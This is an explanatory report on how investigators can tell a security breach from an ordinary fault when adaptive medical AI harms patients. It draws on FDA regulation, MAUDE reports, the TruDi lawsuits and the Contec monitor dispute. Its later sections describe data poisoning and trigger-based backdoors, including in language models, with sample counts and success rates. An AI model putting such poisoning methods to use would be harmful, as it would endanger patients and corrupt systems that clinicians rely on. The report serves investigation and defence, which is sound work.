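# Telling a security breach from an ordinary fault when adaptive medical AI causes harm

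## What is adaptive medical AI, and what are a fault and a breach?

Medical AI is software that uses a model fitted to past patient data to help clinicians diagnose, predict or treat illness. One system checks chest scans for signs of lung scarring. Another monitors a patient's temperature and laboratory results and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Adaptive medical AI changes its behaviour after it enters use, either continuously or through periodic updates. When such a system contributes to harm, investigators have to establish how it behaved at the time, which may differ from how it behaves now, and whether somebody tampered with it.

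A locked model stays fixed in use, giving the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. Authors define "adaptive" differently. Hatherley and Sparrow, in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, reserve the term for systems that go on learning from new data after deployment. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, also count scheduled retraining and recalibration. The wider definition suits questions of harm better, since a bad update can hurt a patient whether it comes from a learning algorithm or from the manufacturer. Under that definition, a model can be locked between updates and still belong to an adaptive system.

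### Four ways a system can change

The most familiar way for medical AI to adapt is periodic retraining by its maker. The company gathers new data, retrains the model, tests it and releases it as a new version. One example is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the targets already set for the original on sensitivity (the share of true cases that the system catches) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). It was tested on patients whose data had not been used in the retraining.

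Retraining changes a model slightly even when it goes as intended. In *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for supervising model updates, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) retrained a sepsis model five times on a growing pool of records from one hospital. Their measure of change in the patient data stayed at zero throughout, yet sensitivity rose from 0.723 in the first version to between 0.742 and 0.753 in the later ones. The later versions therefore detected a net 20 to 30 more patients, roughly, in every thousand with sepsis. This was an improvement, and the experiment used archived records, but it gives some idea of how much a model can shift when nothing has gone wrong.

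A hospital can also retrain a model on its own patients' data. Hatherley and Sparrow suggest models that predict readmission or heart attack risk in a particular community. The hospital, rather than the maker, is then best placed to know what changed and when.

Tuning a model to one patient further narrows the data it learns from. Researchers have explored wearable and implanted devices that learn to recognise one person's abnormal heart rhythms, low blood sugar or oncoming seizures. Two patients may receive identical devices that are running different models a year later.

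In continuous learning, a model changes as new data arrives, without a pause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for the American market. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) applies the term to changes that software makes automatically, as opposed to manual changes, which require a person to act, review or decide. Continuous learning can therefore combine with the local and patient-level kinds. For example, an implant might adjust itself to its wearer without anyone approving each step. One known hazard is "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old and performance drops suddenly, which can happen without an attacker.

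Generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests, adds to this list. The FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI in August 2026. According to Mondaq's summary, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), such a device might change through its prompts, its guardrails or the way it retrieves outside documents, as well as through its underlying model. Its behaviour can therefore change without anyone retraining the model.

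Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish two kinds of variation that these changes produce. Diachronic evolution is variation over time, as when one hospital's system gives a different answer to the same input in June than it did in January. Synchronic variation is variation between copies at the same moment, as when two hospitals enter identical data and get different answers. A maker that retrains centrally and sends one version to everybody produces only variation over time, at least once every customer has installed the update. Local retraining and patient tuning produce both. Variation between copies may well be harder for an investigator to deal with, because an obvious check is to compare a suspect device with other copies, and a mismatch is weaker evidence of a problem when the copies can differ for legitimate reasons.

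Makers can sometimes keep copies alike, and so easier to compare, through federated learning, in which many sites train a shared model while keeping their records on site. If the devices are implants, each one would have to send out what it has learned and accept updates. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that this connection raises the risk of hacking.

### What regulators allow in 2026

Much of this adaptation is still only potential. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, but Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed devices of this type as generally locked after authorisation.

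The main American route for planned change is the predetermined change control plan, or PCCP. A maker submits the plan with its application to market the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains the three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each change that the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol gives the methods for developing, testing and releasing each change, and the performance that the changed device must reach.
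- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, one by one and together.

When the maker later wants to update the device, it checks whether the description lists the change, then whether it has followed the protocol's methods and met the protocol's performance criteria. If both are true, it releases the update without a new submission to the FDA and documents it in its own quality system. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and they usually require a new submission for changes this significant.

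Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in December 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three elements. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, a plan should also state whether changes will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ by clinical site or patient. As written, the American scheme can therefore accommodate all four kinds of change.

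PCCPs are optional, and most makers have not used them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. A device with a PCCP does not necessarily learn in use. Fibresolve, for example, was updated under a PCCP but is a locked device.

The European Union gives makers less room to update their devices. An update may count as a significant change under its Medical Device Regulation and so trigger a new conformity assessment, the review that a device must pass before sale. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, say that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell a static model. The EU's AI Act does allow for predetermined changes, but Afdideh and colleagues find no European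 pathway equivalent to the American plan. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025, and the proposal was still pending before legislators at the end of August 2026. Freyer and colleagues welcome it but note that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when it applies, and open-ended learning is inherently hard to foresee. They also note that devices hospitals build and use themselves are already exempt, under certain conditions, from the conformity assessment that commercial products face. The reform would loosen those conditions.

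China is stricter still and does not allow adaptive learning while a device is in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026). A change to the algorithm itself normally requires a new review. Retraining on new data requires one only if it changes performance by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise, the manufacturer can handle the update internally.

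Continuous learning in clinical use is therefore still rare. This is an inference from the rules and from how these papers describe the market, since none of them gives a count. For now, an investigator is much more likely to face a series of released versions than a model that changed without oversight while in use.

### Faults, breaches and related terms

A fault is a failure with no hostile cause, such as a software bug, a mislabelled record or a loose sensor. Hatherley and Sparrow recount a well-known case in which a model for predicting deaths learned to rate patients with both asthma and pneumonia as low risk, although nobody had tampered with the model or its data. The correlation in the training data was real but misleading, and the model would have endangered patients if hospitals had acted on its ratings.

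A breach is unauthorised access to a system, its data or its updates, or deliberate manipulation of them. Suppose someone uses a technician's stolen password to raise the score at which a sepsis model triggers an alarm. The model still calculates scores as designed, but some patients who would have triggered an alarm before the change no longer do.

Drift is a change over time in the conditions in which a model is used. In covariate shift, the patients or the data change, as when a hospital opens a cancer ward and its patients become sicker on average. In concept drift, the relation between data and outcomes changes, for instance because a new treatment makes the same test result less dangerous. Lee and colleagues cite models of acute kidney injury risk whose calibration (the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies) has worsened over time. Drift can also affect locked models,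 because it can occur without retraining. When drift leads a model to give wrong answers, that failure is a fault, but drift alone is not a failure.

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a model learns. For example, an insider might relabel scans of early tumours as healthy shortly before a hospital's monthly retraining. Adaptive systems are especially vulnerable. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that an attack on a locked system can affect only individual outputs, whereas an attack on an adaptive one could interfere with all its future uses. This contrast applies only to attacks made after release, since a locked model whose original training data were poisoned is compromised from the start. The minimum number of corrupted records an attacker needs has to be determined by experiment.

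False data injection happens between the sensor and the system that reads it. An attacker might intercept the signal from a glucose monitor to an insulin pump and raise the readings, so that the dosing software gives insulin to a patient whose blood sugar is already low. The sensor and the software both work correctly. If the pump adapts to its wearer, it may learn from the false readings, in which case the attack is also poisoning.

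Poisoning and false data injection are both breaches. The examples of the stolen password, the relabelled scans and the altered glucose signal are hypothetical, while the asthma model and the kidney-injury drift come from the research literature.

### Cause and severity

In ordinary speech "breach" sounds grave and "fault" sounds minor, so investigators who use these words may assume how serious an event was before they have evidence. Patient-safety terms help to separate the seriousness of an event from the question of whether it was a breach or a fault. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024), a protocol for reviewing clinical trials, defines four such terms without reference to anyone's intent. An AI error is any inaccurate output of the system. A failure mode is an error that recurs under particular conditions.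 Patient harm is injury or damage to health. An adverse event is an unfavourable outcome during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it.

Kale and colleagues also plan to record errors separately from the severity of their consequences, and to ask whether staff acted on a wrong output, for example by giving a patient a wrong drug that the software recommended. A pharmacist who catches the mistake makes a potentially fatal error harmless, whether a bug or an intruder caused it.

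Cause and severity thus give four combinations, each with a hypothetical case here.

| | Minor effect | Grave effect |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent cause (fault) | A loose lead interrupts a heart-rate signal. A nurse notices the gap and reattaches it. | Mislabelled records enter a retraining run. The updated sepsis model misses patients, who go untreated. |
| Hostile cause (breach) | An intruder opens the settings of a scan-reading system and leaves without changing anything. | An attacker raises the glucose readings sent to an insulin pump. The patient receives a dangerous overdose. |

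An incident can move across a row without any change in its cause. The loose lead is minor because a nurse was nearby, but on an understaffed night the same lead could hide a cardiac arrest. In the two grave cases, it may be hard to tell whether the cause was a fault or a breach, because either can have the same effect. A badly calibrated glucose sensor that reads too high leads to the same overdose as an attacker who raises the numbers.

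The rows are not exclusive either, because a breach often exploits an existing fault. For example, a programmer's oversight might leave update software unable to verify where an update came from. Two years later, an outsider uses the gap to install an altered model. The oversight is a fault and the use of it is a breach, so an accurate account of the incident has to include both. An investigator who stops after finding the bug will miss the intruder. The opposite mistake is also possible. A hospital might find signs of an intrusion in March and blame it for a death in April that drift caused.

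## Why is harm from a changing model hard to trace?

When an AI system may have contributed to a patient's injury, an investigator has to trace the injury back through several steps. Training data are used to update the model, the updated model produces an output from the patient's data, and a clinician decides how to act on that output. Missing evidence about any of these steps can leave the cause unknown. In an adaptive system, the training data and the model also keep changing during the investigation.

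A hypothetical hospital uses software to warn staff about sepsis. The software's model gives each patient a risk score based on vital signs and laboratory results, and an alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. The hospital retrains the model on its own records at the start of every month. After the June update, the software begins to miss patients with sepsis. One of them, a 70-year-old woman, dies in mid-June, and in August her family asks whether the software was to blame.

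### From training data to outcome

Investigators may not be able to recover the data that the model learned from. Hospital staff correct their records all the time, so a diagnosis entered in May may read differently by August. Unless the hospital kept a copy of the data from the day of retraining, the investigator is looking at a different set, in which a wrong label may since have been corrected. Even an approximate copy may not be enough, because, as Hatherley and Sparrow point out, small variations in the data can have significant effects on what a model learns.

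The update also depends on choices such as which records to leave out and where to set the alarm threshold. Many training methods start from random values. An engineer who repeats the June retraining without knowing those choices and starting values may get a model that behaves slightly differently from the one used on the ward.

By August, two more updates have replaced the June version. If the hospital overwrote the old file each time, nobody can run the June version again. A copy from another hospital would not help if that hospital had retrained it. The problem is worse for an implant that tunes itself to each patient, since the only copy of the relevant version may have been inside that patient.

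Investigators also need to know what patient data the model used. The woman's chart shows the results that the laboratory eventually filed, but the model may have calculated her score an hour before one of them arrived. Many systems also draw on equipment from several companies. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes d-Nav, an app that predicts insulin doses. The patient can type in glucose readings, or a linked meter can send them through the cloud. Parts of the app can run on the phone while others run elsewhere, so the evidence about a single dose may be spread across several machines.

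Mitra and colleagues explain that attackers can inject false data through a connected device, so an investigator who examines only the AI device and finds it clean has not ruled out a breach. They cite a study of reports to the FDA in which more than 80% of the events with machine-learning devices involved trouble acquiring data, meaning the device captured either no data or incorrect data. They use this figure to argue that such devices are exposed to attack, but loose sensors and poor-quality images would explain it just as well, and it does not show how many of the events were attacks.

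A model's harmful output may leave no record. When a sepsis alert fails, it usually fails by not sounding an alarm. If the hospital stores alarms but not scores, it has no entry for a patient the software missed. Investigators can't tell from the alarm log whether her score was just under the threshold, far below it, or never calculated.

It is also hard to tell whether the clinician followed the system's output. Hatherley and Sparrow describe two opposite errors. In alert fatigue, staff who have seen an alert too often stop responding to it. In automation bias, they rely on the system instead of looking for information themselves. The patient's chart rarely shows which of these happened, if either did. For example, either an alarm at five in the morning or the nurse's own suspicion may have prompted an order for antibiotics at six. If no alarm sounded, it is even harder to establish whether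 its absence reassured anyone. Investigators can ask staff, but staff will be answering weeks later, knowing that the patient died. Hatherley and Sparrow add that clinicians who do not understand what an update changed may struggle to identify which factors mattered in their own decisions.

Finally, sepsis kills some patients who receive prompt and correct treatment, so the woman might have died in June even with a perfect alert and an attentive nurse.

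### The counterfactual question

A claim that the system caused the harm is a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. It depends on whether this patient would still have been harmed if the hospital had been running the previous version, or if the data had not been tampered with, with everything else the same.

An update can help patients overall even if tampering with its training data harmed some of them. Suppose that an insider falsified some of the records used for the June update, but the rest of the new data were good enough for the June version to catch more cases than the May version did. The update helped patients overall compared with May, but the tampering may still have led to deaths that a June version trained on unaltered data would have prevented. Conversely, an insider's changes might be too few to move any patient's score across the threshold, while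 the update fails because of an ordinary fault and a patient is injured. The hospital has then had a breach and an injury, but the breach did not cause the injury.

An engineer who has both versions and the original inputs can find out whether the alarm would have sounded, but that doesn't show what the staff would have done or whether it would have helped. In an invented example, the May version would have missed 200 of 1,000 patients with sepsis, and the June version misses those 200 plus 100 more. Staff would have treated perhaps 60 of those 100 sooner if the alarm had sounded. In the other 40 cases, they either spotted the illness without the alarm or would have dismissed it. If earlier treatment would have saved 12 of the 60, the update led to 12 deaths.

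Suppose that 90 of the 300 missed patients died. The hospital has 90 charts, and nothing in them identifies the 12. It could rerun the May version and exclude the patients for whom neither version would have raised an alarm, but the software cannot narrow the group further. A hospital can therefore have good reason to think that an update caused deaths and still be unable to tell a particular family whether it caused their relative's death.

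The assumption about overlap also matters, because if the two versions miss different patients, more than 100 of the 300 would have triggered an alarm in May, even though the totals are the same. An investigator who has only the two sensitivity figures can work out only that the earlier version had at least a one in three chance of catching a given patient among the 300.

### Four possible causes of the missed cases

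At least four different events could lie behind the June failure.

- On the day of the update, the laboratory changes the code under which it reports lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe sepsis. The alert no longer recognises the result and fills in a normal value.
- A records clerk misreads a coding rule and labels a batch of septic patients as free of sepsis. The hospital retrains the model on these labels.
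- An employee deliberately changes the labels on a batch of septic patients' records shortly before the retraining.
- An intruder replaces the new model file with an altered one that gives lower scores.

| Cause | Fault or breach | Where it enters the chain | Would the May version have raised the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed laboratory code | Fault | Patient input | Often not, since it would receive the same false normal value |
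| Mislabelled batch | Fault | Training data | Probably, for many of the patients |
| Falsified records | Breach (data poisoning) | Training data | Probably, for many of the patients |
| Replaced model file | Breach | Model version | Probably, and so might the genuine June version |

On the night the woman fell ill, her nurse saw a raised temperature, slightly low blood pressure and no alert. She would have seen the same under any of the four causes. She had little reason to question the lack of an alert, because most patients on most nights do not have sepsis and do not trigger the alert either. Early sepsis is easy to mistake for a less serious infection, which is why the hospital wanted an alert. Even a good model misses some cases, so a doctor who reviewed only this case could reasonably attribute it to the known limits of the software.

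Looking at more patients helps only a little. The missed cases begin in June whatever the cause, so the timing suggests the update is to blame even when the laboratory is responsible. The clerk and the dishonest employee are even harder to tell apart. If they mislabelled the same records in the same way, retraining with the same settings would produce the same model, and the two cases would differ only in what the person intended. Any evidence that separates the four causes has to come from sources other than the patients, such as laboratory, retraining and server records.

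### The FDA's adverse event database

The FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, known as MAUDE, is an obvious place to look for real cases. Makers, importers and health facilities must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, and MAUDE holds these reports. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined what can be learned about AI devices from MAUDE. They matched its reports to devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled products that the agency had authorised from 2010 through 2023 by its routes for low- and moderate-risk devices. Their dataset links 823 devices to 943 reports. They analysed how complete the forms were and read some of the written accounts.

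Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are bad, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. We also can't convert the counts into rates without knowing how often people use each device. Nor does a low count show that a product is safe. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients.

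The reports are also a weak guide to what caused the harm. Two record a death, but the accompanying accounts describe both deaths as unrelated to the device. Another concerns a patient who received a negative result from HeartFlow, a system for analysing heart scans, and later developed serious chest pain. A further scan showed that the result had been wrong. The report classes the event as an injury, but the company's investigation traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues suspect that people filing reports may be classifying events by what happened to the patient, whether or not the device caused it. Such a report records the harm at the end of the causal chain but leaves the reader to guess what led to it.

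None of the 943 reports includes the event's location, and 32% lack its date, compared with about 22% of device reports in general. These gaps would be especially damaging for an adaptive system, because an investigator needs the date to work out which version was running and the location to tell which hospital's copy was involved.

Drift is not a reportable event, even when it makes a model less accurate. A malfunction is reportable if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury were it to happen again, and drift does not fit that description. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because its estimate left a 20% chance of no disease. But if the device gives the same estimate to a hundred patients and only 30 have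 the disease, something is wrong. Because each report describes one case, it cannot show an error that is visible only across the group.

The sepsis alert would present the same problem. Staff might report the woman's death, but a reader of that single report could not tell an ordinary miss from the first sign of a failed update. The report would not show intent either, because the form's event types are malfunction, injury and death, and any of these can follow from a fault or a breach. Babic and colleagues propose that makers should also report every quarter, flagging significant updates to the training data and substantial changes in where or how a device is used. This would give investigators a list of changes to compare with the dates of injuries, but it would not show which change, if any, had caused them.

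### The TruDi surgical navigation system

TruDi, a device that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations, is suspected of causing serious injuries. In 2021 its supplier, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. There is no evidence that TruDi learns while in use or that anyone has hacked it. The dispute is over one known change to the software, which should be easier to investigate than a model that changes every month.

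In February 2026, Reuters compared the reports before and after that change. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, without AI, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then the agency has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved the system giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and two allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

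That is roughly nine times as many reports a year as before. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the AI caused the injuries. Reuters does not give the number of operations, and if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would be about the same. Staff may also report problems more readily when a device has a new, heavily advertised feature. The reports may be incomplete, and the FDA does not intend them to determine what caused an incident. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its description of what the reports show is fair. Even so, a lack of credible evidence that the AI caused harm would not show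 that it was harmless.

Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph's suit claims that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Fernihough's claims that the AI made the system inconsistent and unreliable. Tangermann's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* reports that her suit also alleges Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. If true, this would reflect on the company's standards, but it would not establish whether the display was wrong during Fernihough's operation. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. Reuters could not verify the claims.

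Before suing Acclarent, Ralph asked a Texas court to let her question the company under oath and obtain its documents. Justice Walker (2024) writes in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* that Ralph hoped to find out whether her injuries came from the surgeon's negligence, from a failure by the doctor responsible for neuromonitoring (tracking the nervous system during surgery) to read or pass on information, or from a defect in the device, particularly its AI. Her lawyer told the court that the evidence so far was inconclusive. The surgeon's records showed that he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, and the monitoring company's representative indicated that everything had seemed to be working properly.

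The trial court granted her request, but in June 2024 the appeals court ordered it to reverse that decision because Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning Acclarent before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on the company. The ruling was procedural and did not decide what caused her stroke. It came two weeks before the date she gave as her deadline to sue, so she had to decide whether to do so without first seeing Acclarent's evidence about the software.

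In the latest development, the Fifth Court of Appeals in Texas rejected a petition from Acclarent on 21 September 2026 over the disclosure of redacted passages in lawsuit documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, an Arabic article about who is responsible when medical AI goes wrong. This decision too was about access to evidence, and the newspaper stresses that it was not a finding that the technology had injured anyone.

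Asharq Al-Awsat also notes that if an instrument's position on the screen differs from its true position, the cause could be the AI, the instrument tracking, or how staff set up and used the system. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors instead concern the location of instruments, so at least some may have arisen outside the AI. The company's documents could show how it tested the new software. But to explain either stroke, the plaintiffs would also need to establish what the screen showed during the operation, how far that was from the instrument's true position, and whether the surgeon would have moved differently if the screen had been correct.

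## Which attacks cause errors that look ordinary?

An attacker can harm patients through medical AI by feeding it false data or by changing its software. Hospitals also get bad data and bad software by accident, so each kind of attack resembles an ordinary fault.

### Falsified readings and faulty sensors

An attacker who injects false data can cause the same kinds of error as a sensor that has come loose or lost its calibration. In either case, staff may see an odd reading, or a plausible one that leads to the wrong dose.

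Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, argue that false inputs are hard to spot because the models are often too complex to explain and patients vary so much that a strange value may be genuine. Patients or hospital staff often connect the sensors themselves, and an insulin app might accept several brands of glucose meter, each with its own weaknesses.

Investigators can compare the value that the sensor stored with the value that the software received. If both are wrong in the same way, the sensor is the likely source, although someone may have tampered with it. If the values differ, something changed the data on the way, but not necessarily an attacker. Mitra and colleagues list a recall of 126,271 units of Dario, an app for people with diabetes. The recall was issued because some Android versions could log one glucose reading twice. An investigator comparing the meter with the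 app would have found a mismatch, even though the cause was a bug.

Missing data is just as ambiguous. In another report that Mitra and colleagues cite, a heart monitor failed to detect an abnormal rhythm because of a Bluetooth problem. An attacker who blocked the signal could have caused the same failure.

### Altered images and scanner artefacts

An artefact is a mark or distortion in a scan that matches nothing in the patient's body. Movement, metal implants and software errors can all cause artefacts. Mitra and colleagues describe a recall of 828 CT scanners whose software could produce artefacts or mislabel an image's orientation. Poor image quality, with 421 entries, was the most common problem in the adverse event reports they gathered on AI devices.

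An attacker could edit a stored scan to hide a tumour or add one. A subtler method is the adversarial example, an input altered to make a model misread it. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, 2022) mentions the best-known case, road signs that a car's vision system misreads. In a scan, the changes may be too faint for a radiologist to notice, so the error would look like those the AI sometimes makes on untouched scans.

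Artefacts from a faulty scanner tend to recur in different patients on the same machine or software version, while deliberate edits may appear only in chosen patients. Mitra and colleagues identify the hospital's image archive as a possible entry point for false data in one breast cancer detection product. If the scanner still holds its original image, investigators can compare it with the archived copy. A difference does not prove tampering, because archives sometimes compress or convert images.

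### Tampered updates and botched ones

An update can make a system worse because an intruder replaced the file or because the maker released a bad one. In both cases, staff see performance fall from the day of installation.

Many makers attach a digital signature to their files, a code that lets a device check that a file came from the maker and hasn't changed since it was signed. A file that fails this check may come from an attacker, or it may be corrupted or wrongly packaged. A valid signature doesn't rule out tampering before the maker signed the file. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, cites the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders got into a software company's production process and thousands of organisations received the altered product. A poisoned medical model could reach hospitals in the same way, with the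 maker's valid signature on it.

### The Contec CMS8000 patient monitor

In 2025 a US government agency and a security company examined a suspicious update function in the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made vital-signs monitor, and disagreed about whether it was malicious. The monitor is not adaptive AI, but investigators could disagree in the same way about the update function of a device that is.

*Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes tests on three versions of the patient monitor's built-in software. All three contained a function that connects to a fixed internet address, copies the files it finds there and overwrites the monitor's own files with them. Public records linked the address to a university, not to a device maker or hospital. In a simulated network, as soon as the monitor started up, it also sent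 a fictitious patient's data to the address.

CISA judged it very unlikely that the function was just an unusual way of delivering updates. The function doesn't check that the files are genuine, track their versions or record which ones it has replaced, so a hospital could not know what software its monitors were running. CISA also noted that using an IP address offers some deniability, since a domain name would create a formal link to whoever registered it.

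Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concludes instead that the monitor was supposed to fetch updates from the hospital's own computer. The company's researchers bought a monitor, extracted its software and found the same function, but they also read the manuals. In them, Contec and its resellers print the address and tell hospitals to assign it to the central monitoring computer on their internal network. On this reading, Contec's mistake was to pick an address that also exists on the public internet, which the monitor will try to connect to if the hospital has set up its network differently. The researchers could start an update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was booting.

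The two accounts largely agree on what the code does. Claroty's explanation seems more likely because it accounts for the choice of address, and CISA's document does not discuss the manuals. But Claroty overstates its findings when it says they demonstrate a lack of malicious intent. They show that an innocent explanation fits, and someone who wanted a backdoor might well choose one that had such an explanation. CISA's evidence has a similar weakness, since a careless engineer could also leave out the checks and records. The public vulnerability record, in a March 2025 version reproduced by GCVE (2025), is more cautious than CISA's title. According to the record, a user's attempt to update the monitor triggers the function, which "could serve as a backdoor".

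The danger exists whoever is right, because Claroty's researchers had already shown in 2022 that they could exploit the design to take over a monitor and fake a patient's vital signs. When CISA published its findings, the FDA knew of no related security incidents, injuries or deaths. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because the function keeps no record of the files it overwrites. The FDA advised staff to look for differences between the vital signs on the screen and the patient's actual condition, but a loose sensor would also cause such differences.

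In July 2025 the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) announced a patch from Contec that removes the monitor's networking, so the monitor can be used only at the bedside. The patch closes the route but doesn't show why it was there.

### Poisoned records and mislabelled ones

If enough training records wrongly label sick patients as healthy, the model will miss sick patients, whether somebody falsified the labels or entered them carelessly. Drift can produce a similar fall in accuracy.

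A more selective attack trains the model to give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger is present, such as a small mark on an image or a particular phrase in a patient's notes. The model otherwise behaves normally. Researchers call this a backdoor too, although it is a learned behavior and does not let anyone into the device. The model can pass standard tests if the test cases do not contain the trigger.

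The trigger can also be a characteristic of the patients. In one of Abtahi's hypothetical cases, a radiology system misses early lung cancers mainly in certain demographic groups. Doctors already know that some groups receive worse care, so they might attribute the errors to familiar bias. In another case, a poisoned system recommends certain medicines too often, which looks like normal variation between clinicians.

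Checking the training labels against the original scans and test results can help separate drift from mislabelling, because drift alone leaves the labels correct. If the labels are wrong, the editing history may show who changed them and when. A clerk who misunderstands a rule will probably make the same mistake with every patient it covers, while a saboteur might choose one group of patients or act just before a retraining. These patterns are only tendencies, because a coding rule may also apply mainly to one group.

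The editing history may also look normal. Abtahi assumes an attacker who already handles the data at work, such as a radiology technician or research coordinator, so the log would show an authorised person doing a routine task. Carefully constructed records can also pass quality checks, which are designed to catch technical failures and honest labelling errors. In the paper's most speculative case, people pose as patients and give false medical histories. The clinic accurately records what they say, so the false information enters the training data without anyone breaking into a computer or altering a file.

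### How many poisoned records does an attack need?

Abtahi's paper draws on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a model, however large its training set. The table gives the figures as the paper reports them. The success rate is how often an input containing the trigger produces the attacker's chosen behaviour.

| Type of model | Poisoned samples | Success rate | Size of training data | Test conditions |
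|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained to follow instructions | 250–500 | 60–80% | 1–100 million tokens (words or parts of words) | Standard language datasets |
| Language model tuned on human feedback | 100–250 | 60–75% | 1,000–100,000 samples | Synthetic feedback |
| Convolutional network, which analyses images | 100–500 | 70–95% | 10,000–1 million images | General image collections and some medical ones |
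| Vision transformer, a newer kind of image model | 200–400 | 65–85% | 100,000–1 million images | Image benchmarks |
| Language model trained by several institutions | 250 | At least 60% | 10,000 samples per institution | Simulation with one attacker |
| Agent that learns by trial and error | 150–300 | 65–80% | 10,000–50,000 episodes | Simulated environments |

According to the paper, an attack on an image model needs roughly 200 to 400 poisoned images, whether the training set holds 10,000 images or a million. In the larger set, 250 poisoned images would be 0.025% of the total, too few to stand out in a statistical check.

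Abtahi attributes this to repetition. Training usually involves three to five passes through the data, so 250 poisoned records produce 750 to 1,250 exposures, however many clean records there are. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the clean records might still outweigh the poisoned ones. Presumably they don't because few of them contain the trigger, so they don't contradict what the model learns from the poisoned records. If so, the low numbers apply to backdoors, and an attacker who wanted to make a model worse for everybody would probably need more poisoned records as the clean data grew.

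The evidence is also further from clinical practice than the paper's abstract implies. All the figures come from laboratory experiments, many of them on general text and images. The largest language models covered have 13 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and the paper acknowledges that hospitals increasingly use much larger ones. The paper also cites a 2018 study for vision transformers, which did not exist then, although an appendix lists further studies that may be the real source. The experiments support the conclusion that small-scale poisoning can work, but not that 250 records would compromise a particular hospital's system.

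The paper's eight clinical scenarios, including the biased medicine recommendations and the fake patients, are hypothetical, as is the lung cancer case from its introduction. Abtahi rates confidence in five of the scenarios as medium, meaning they rest on similar studies in related fields, and in the other three as low. None is rated high, which requires direct support from experiments relevant to health care.

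The detection delays are also estimates, based on expert judgement rather than measurements from real attacks. The headline range is 6–12 months, but individual scenarios range from 3–6 months for a poisoned operating-room scheduler to 3–5 years for an organ allocation system. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same paper, presented the delays as something its analysis had demonstrated, while the journal version more accurately says "we estimate".

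### Why federated learning hides the source

In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends a coordinator only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The coordinator combines the changes from all the hospitals and sends out a new version for the next round of training. Keeping the records at the hospitals protects patients' privacy, but it also prevents the coordinator from searching them for false entries.

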